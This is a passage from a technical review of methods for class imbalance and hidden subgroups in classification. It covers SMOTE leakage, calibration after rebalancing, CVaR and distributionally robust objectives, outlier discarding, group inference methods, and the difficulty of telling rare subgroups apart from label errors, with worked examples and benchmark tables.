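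Published applications may overstate the benefit of resampling. Intharah and colleagues estimate that 37% of them apply SMOTE before splitting the data into training and test sets, so synthetic training points can contain information about test examples. They also describe more than 20 studies of premature birth whose near-perfect results got much worse when other researchers split the data first.

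### The loss of calibrated probabilities

A model is calibrated if, among the patients to whom it gives a 10% risk, about 10% fall ill. Training on balanced classes makes the model miscalibrated, because it learns probabilities for a population in which half the patients are ill. If 10% of patients are actually ill, a patient with a true risk of 10% gets a predicted risk of 50%.

In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) tested rebalancing on ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients. They trained each model on the original data and on data balanced by undersampling, copying minority cases or SMOTE. No method improved AUC overall, and SMOTE lowered it by about 0.01. All three raised the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, by 0.03 to 0.08. For comparison, predicting a 10% risk for everyone in a population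 where 10% are ill gives a Brier score of 0.09.

After undersampling or weighting, a developer can recover the original probabilities by dividing the odds by the factor that the balancing introduced. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) found that this correction does not work for SMOTE, because SMOTE changes the shape of the minority class as well as its share, so a developer has to recalibrate the model on data with the original shares. In the paper's tests on five datasets with tree-based models, however, SMOTE did little damage to calibration and usually improved the ranking enough to justify it, while the damage from undersampling grew steeply with imbalance. Andersen and colleagues found no such improvement in ranking on a larger and more varied set of tasks.

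Moving the threshold avoids the problem because it doesn't change the model's predicted probabilities. It also lets users of the same model choose different thresholds, for example a screening programme that can tolerate many false alarms and a surgeon who can't.

### When no threshold is good enough

All these methods work within the set of boundaries the model can draw. In the three-cluster mixture, a linear classifier that recognises the common negatives can get half the rare ones right only by moving its cut-off to the centre of the rare cluster, where it misclassifies 99.997% of the positives. Class weights don't address the problem, because the two classes are already the same size. Group weights and group DRO can only change which group has the highest error, since every linear rule has a worst-group error of at least 50%.

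Oversampling can make matters worse. If a developer adds rare negatives until they are as numerous as the common ones, the negatives' average moves to the positives' centre. LDA relies on the difference between the class averages, so it can no longer separate the two classes.

The same remedies work well with a second cut-off. When the rare subgroup makes up one in 3,000 of its class, moving the upper cut-off halfway between the positives and the rare cluster reduces the subgroup's error from 50% to 2.3% and raises the overall error only from 2.3% to 3.4%.

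## Finding unlabelled subgroups and enlarging the model

Group weights and group DRO require a group label for every training example, so they can't target hidden subgroups, whose examples have no such labels. A developer who suspects hidden subgroups can train on the examples with the highest losses, regardless of group, or try to infer the groups. A larger model may also fit a rare subgroup without any group information.

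### Training on the worst-off share

In services such as speech recognition, the operator often doesn't know which users belong to a minority. If those users get worse results, some leave, and the next training set contains even fewer of them. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) proposes a training objective that protects every group that makes up more than a chosen share α of the data.

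The simplest objective of this kind is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average loss over the fraction α of training examples with the highest losses. No group that makes up at least α of the training examples can have a higher average loss than this. The developer doesn't need group labels, because the bound covers every such group.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, give the equivalent "dual" form, which is easier to minimise. It is the smallest value, over all thresholds η, of

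η + (1/α) × average of (ℓ − η)₊,

where ℓ is an example's loss and (ℓ − η)₊ is the amount by which it exceeds η, or zero if it doesn't. The best η is the loss that a share α of the examples exceed. Examples with losses below η have no effect on training.

Hashimoto and colleagues use a broader objective. They consider every reweighting of the data for which the average of (weight − 1)² is at most r, and minimise the highest weighted loss. The dual form becomes

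η + C × √(average of (ℓ − η)₊²), with C = √(1 + r).

(They print 2r where their definition of the reweightings requires r, the constant given by Zhai and colleagues.) Each example above the threshold now gets a weight proportional to its excess loss, so the highest losses count most.

Hashimoto and colleagues set r to (1/α − 1)² to protect groups that make up at least a fraction α of the data. For α = 10%, this gives r = 81, which is larger than necessary because r = 1/α − 1 = 9 already covers every such group. With r = 81, the objective also covers every subset that makes up at least 1.2% of the data.

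They tested the method on a system that suggests words as people type. In a simulation based on answers from 1,000 crowdworkers, median satisfaction among users typing African-American English rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share who would keep using the system rose from 70% to 85%. Both measures fell slightly for users typing standard American English.

### A worst tenth that includes label errors

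Suppose a training set has 100 examples, and each example's loss is the negative log of the probability that the model assigns to its recorded label.

- 86 ordinary examples have a probability of 95%, so their loss is 0.05.
- Ten examples from a rare subgroup have a probability of 20%, so their loss is 1.61.
- Four mislabelled examples look like ordinary ones. The model gives their wrong labels a probability of 5%, so their loss is 3.00.

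The worst tenth consists of the four label errors and six of the rare examples. Its average loss is 2.16. The table shows how much weight each kind of example gets in the next training step.

| Objective | Ordinary examples | Rare subgroup | Label errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 86% | 10% | 4% |
| Worst tenth | 0% | 60% | 40% |
| Broader objective, r = 9 | 0% | 43% | 57% |
| Broader objective, r = 81 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

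A model can lower the worst-tenth loss without improving on the rare subgroup. If it becomes less confident about ordinary examples, giving their correct labels 80% probability instead of 95%, the loss on the label errors and the worst-tenth loss both fall to 1.61. Doubling the probability of the rare examples' correct labels, from 20% to 40%, would lower the worst-tenth loss only to 1.75. The drop in confidence raises the average loss from 0.32 to 0.42, so training on the average would not reward it.

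Zhai and colleagues found this sensitivity in COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. Training on the worst share gave lower and less stable accuracy than ordinary training. The problem disappeared after they removed the 1,000 highest-loss examples of 5,049 over five rounds. It returned when they flipped 20% of the remaining labels, which reduced the accuracy of ordinary training only slightly. Flipping labels gives clearer evidence than removing high-loss examples, because the removal may also have discarded correctly labelled examples that were hard to classify.

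### Discarding the highest losses first

Zhai and colleagues propose discarding the share ε of examples with the highest losses at each step and training on the worst share α of the rest. In the example above, ε = 4% removes exactly the four label errors, but ε = 14% also removes the whole rare subgroup. Even ε = 4% would fail if the model gave the rare examples' correct labels a probability of only 2%. Their loss would then be 3.9, higher than that of the label errors, so discarding the top four would remove rare examples and keep every label error.

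On CelebA, where the researchers defined 16 overlapping groups, worst-group accuracy was 53.9% with ordinary training, 66.4% with CVaR and 72.2% with CVaR after discarding. These figures depend on group labels in the validation set, which is used to choose between trained models. Zhai and colleagues tried several ways of choosing without these labels and found none satisfactory. With discarding, an α of 25% worked best, although the smallest group was only about 0.8% of the data, so the group's size would have been a poor guide to choosing α.

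Their guarantee is also weak for rare groups. It limits the worst group's loss to three times the objective or to

(3σ/α) × √(ε/(1 − ε)),

whichever is larger, where σ² is an upper limit on the average squared loss. With σ = 1 and ε = 1%, the second quantity is 3 for a group with 10% of the data and 30 for a group with 1%. For comparison, guessing between two labels gives a loss of 0.69.

*Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) extends the approach to models that predict the time until an event such as death. The developer still has to choose both shares.

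### Inferring the groups

A developer can try to reconstruct the groups instead of treating every high loss alike. GEORGE, a method from Sohoni and colleagues, trains an ordinary model and clusters its internal features within each class. It then retrains with group DRO, using the clusters as groups. This works only if the first model's features separate the subgroups.

Just Train Twice (JTT), a method from 2021, trains one model, then gives the training examples it misclassifies more weight when training a second. On Waterbirds, a first model that relies on the background tends to misclassify birds on unusual backgrounds, which are the rare groups. A model that fits every training label makes no mistakes on the training set, so the first model must be kept from fitting them all. Its mistakes will also include mislabelled examples.

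In *ProME*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) measure how much closer an example's features are to the average for its own class than to the average for the other class. They split the training set in half by this measure and train the network to do about equally well on both halves. They then refit the last layer on validation data with group labels. The table compares their worst-group accuracy with earlier published results they collected.

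| Method | Use of group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments (toxic comments) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 74.9% | 46.9% | 55.6% |
| XRM (inferred groups) with group DRO | None | 88.1% | 89.1% | 72.2% |
| JTT | Validation: choosing the model | 86.7% | 81.1% | 69.3% |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation: fitting and choosing | 92.9% | 88.3% | 70.1% |
| ProME | Validation: fitting and choosing | 93.1% | 89.3% | 78.7% |
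| Group DRO | Training, and validation for choosing | 91.4% | 88.9% | 70.0% |

The earlier results come from different experimental set-ups, so small differences mean little. But XRM, which used no group labels, did much better than ordinary training and about as well as group DRO on two of the three datasets.

ProME's results are weaker evidence about inferred groups, because its accuracy depended mostly on the labelled validation data. On Waterbirds, four versions of the first stage differed by 12.2 percentage points in worst-group accuracy before the last layer was refitted and by 1.25 points afterwards. Worst-group accuracy was 90.7% without the penalty that uses the inferred halves and 90.3% with it.

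A stricter test used no group labels in training or in choosing the model. In *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, Kim, Jo and Chae (2026) adapted TabPFN, a pretrained network that classifies rows of a table by comparing them with labelled rows. They clustered the network's features within each class and applied group DRO to the clusters. Across five datasets, average worst-group accuracy was 47.9% for the original network, 62.9% for GEORGE and 72.6% for the adapted network.

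The inferred groups don't always help. On income data from Massachusetts, the same adaptation lowered worst-group accuracy from 77.0% to 70.9%. The gains elsewhere may come partly from balancing the classes. Every cluster lies within one class, so group DRO gives more weight to a class whose clusters have high losses.

### When the minority group itself changes

Correctly labelled groups can still contain rare, unlabelled subgroups. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, tested what happens when a minority group's training examples don't represent the whole group. In CelebA, none of the blond men in the training set wore glasses, while all of those in the test set did. In a version of MNIST with coloured digits, they rotated the minority group's test images by 90 degrees.

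Their own method adds a safeguard to group DRO. At each step, it moves an example's features a short distance in the direction that raises the loss, then trains on the result. The distance is inversely proportional to the square root of the group's size, so on Waterbirds the features of the 56 waterbirds on land can move about eight times as far as those of the 3,498 landbirds on land.

The table shows worst-group accuracy on the usual test data and after the shift. LISA trains on mixtures of pairs of images, and PDE starts with a small balanced training set and gradually enlarges it.

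| Method | CelebA, usual | CelebA, shifted | Coloured digits, usual | Coloured digits, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 89.3% | 59.8% | 73.1% | 65.9% |
| LISA | 89.3% | 60.6% | 73.3% | 42.9% |
| Last-layer retraining | 80.7% | 50.3% | 59.8% | 28.0% |
| PDE | 91.0% | 56.3% | 72.6% | 65.3% |
| Jo and colleagues | 90.4% | 72.1% | 73.6% | 71.8% |

PDE had the highest accuracy on the usual CelebA test and lost 35 points after the shift, though its shifted result varied by about 11 points between runs. The method of Jo and colleagues lost 18 points, so it reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Every method in the shifted tests used the true group labels, so the tests don't show how methods that infer groups would perform, though these methods also have to learn from the same incomplete sample of blond men.

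### Adding capacity

A developer can also give the model more capacity without knowing which examples are rare, for example by using more Gaussians per class or more trainable layers. In the three-cluster mixture, a second cut-off was enough to remove most of the rare subgroup's error.

The right amount of capacity is usually unknown, so it matters whether too much does harm. Bolatov and colleagues fitted MDA with up to 71 Gaussians per class to 300 points, and found that test error could be lower when the two classes had similar numbers of Gaussians than when the numbers were very unequal. They don't explain why. One possible reason is that many narrow Gaussians, each covering only a few training points, give a class a high density near those points and a very low density elsewhere. Away from those points, MDA would then favour the other class if it had a single broad Gaussian. In their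 two-dimensional case, the boundary stayed close to the correct model's, so MDA did not need exactly the right number of clusters.

How much this shows about rare subgroups depends on the distance between the clusters, which the paper reports inconsistently. For the 50-dimensional test, the text gives μ a length of 2, but the formula in the figure's caption gives it a length of 5. The caption for the two-dimensional case gives a length of 1. With σ = 1 and a rare share of 10%, the best rule's overall error is about 19% at length 1, 2.8% at length 2 and less than one in a million at length 5. At length 1, even the best rule misses 56% of the rare subgroup, so a boundary close to it would still misclassify much of that subgroup. The paper also reports only the overall error for this test, not the error on the rare subgroup.

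Extra capacity doesn't help if the problem is the training objective. When Kim and colleagues retrained essentially all of TabPFN's parameters to minimize average loss, worst-group accuracy stayed at 48.0%. It rose to 72.6% when they used group DRO on the inferred groups and changed only 0.016% of the parameters.

### More capacity or more examples

In the three-cluster mixture, a developer using a linear model has to add capacity before more examples of the rare subgroup can help.

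Once the model can represent the subgroup, the number of rare examples limits how accurately it can be fitted. A cluster's centre, estimated from m examples with d features, is off by about √(d/m) standard deviations. The 300-point test has about 15 rare negatives and 50 features, so the estimate is off by 1.8 standard deviations. For comparison, neighbouring centres in the mixture are four standard deviations apart if μ has length 2. Reducing the error to 0.1 would take 5,000 rare examples. Since these make up 5% of the data, a developer sampling at random would need to collect 100,000 examples to get that many.

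Targeted collection would be 20 times as efficient, but the developer would have to recognise the subgroup first.

Results from Wang and colleagues show how much new examples can improve worst-group accuracy without any increase in model capacity. They kept a trained network's features fixed and refitted only the last layer on data with balanced groups. On Waterbirds, whose smallest training group has 56 images, worst-group accuracy was 73.8% after refitting on training images and 92.5% after refitting on validation images. On CelebA, whose smallest training group has 1,387 images, it was 87.6% and 89.4%, respectively.

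The benefit can't come only from having more rare examples, because CelebA's validation set contains just 182 blond men, compared with 1,387 in the training set. The network had already trained on those 1,387, so their features probably looked more distinct than those of new images.

### When a subgroup looks like an error

Without subgroup labels or further assumptions, no method can reliably distinguish a rare but valid subgroup from a cluster of errors. Suppose a cluster of examples resembles the positives, but every example in it is labelled negative. The cluster may be a rare subgroup, or an annotator may have misunderstood the instructions. The training data can be identical in both cases, so any given algorithm would produce the same classifier in both.

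If that classifier labels a share q of the cluster negative, its error on the cluster is 1 − q if the labels are right and q if they are wrong, so it is at least 50% in one of the two cases. More data from the same source doesn't help, because the new examples would have the same labels. This problem is harder than Feldman's singletons, where a second example from the subgroup may show whether the first was an outlier.

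Waterbirds, for example, mislabels three species of landbird, including the western meadowlark, as waterbirds. A meadowlark in a forest with the label "waterbird" has the same mismatch between background and label as a real waterbird on land. Both are likely to have high losses, so JTT or CVaR would tend to give both more weight. After Jo and colleagues corrected the labels, group DRO's worst-group accuracy rose from 90.6% to 94.1%.

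Hashimoto and colleagues left open whether an algorithm could protect unknown groups and also resist outliers. Zhai and colleagues answer that it can, assuming limits on the share of outliers, ε, and on the size of losses on clean data. They also prove that if the only known limit is on the average squared loss, no algorithm can guarantee an excess loss below order √ε on the worst-off share of the data.

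One could also assume that label errors occur at random. A large cluster with one consistent label would then be unlikely to consist of errors. This assumption fails for the meadowlarks, because a whole species was mislabelled. Checking a sample of high-loss examples by hand requires neither assumption, if the person checking knows the right labels.
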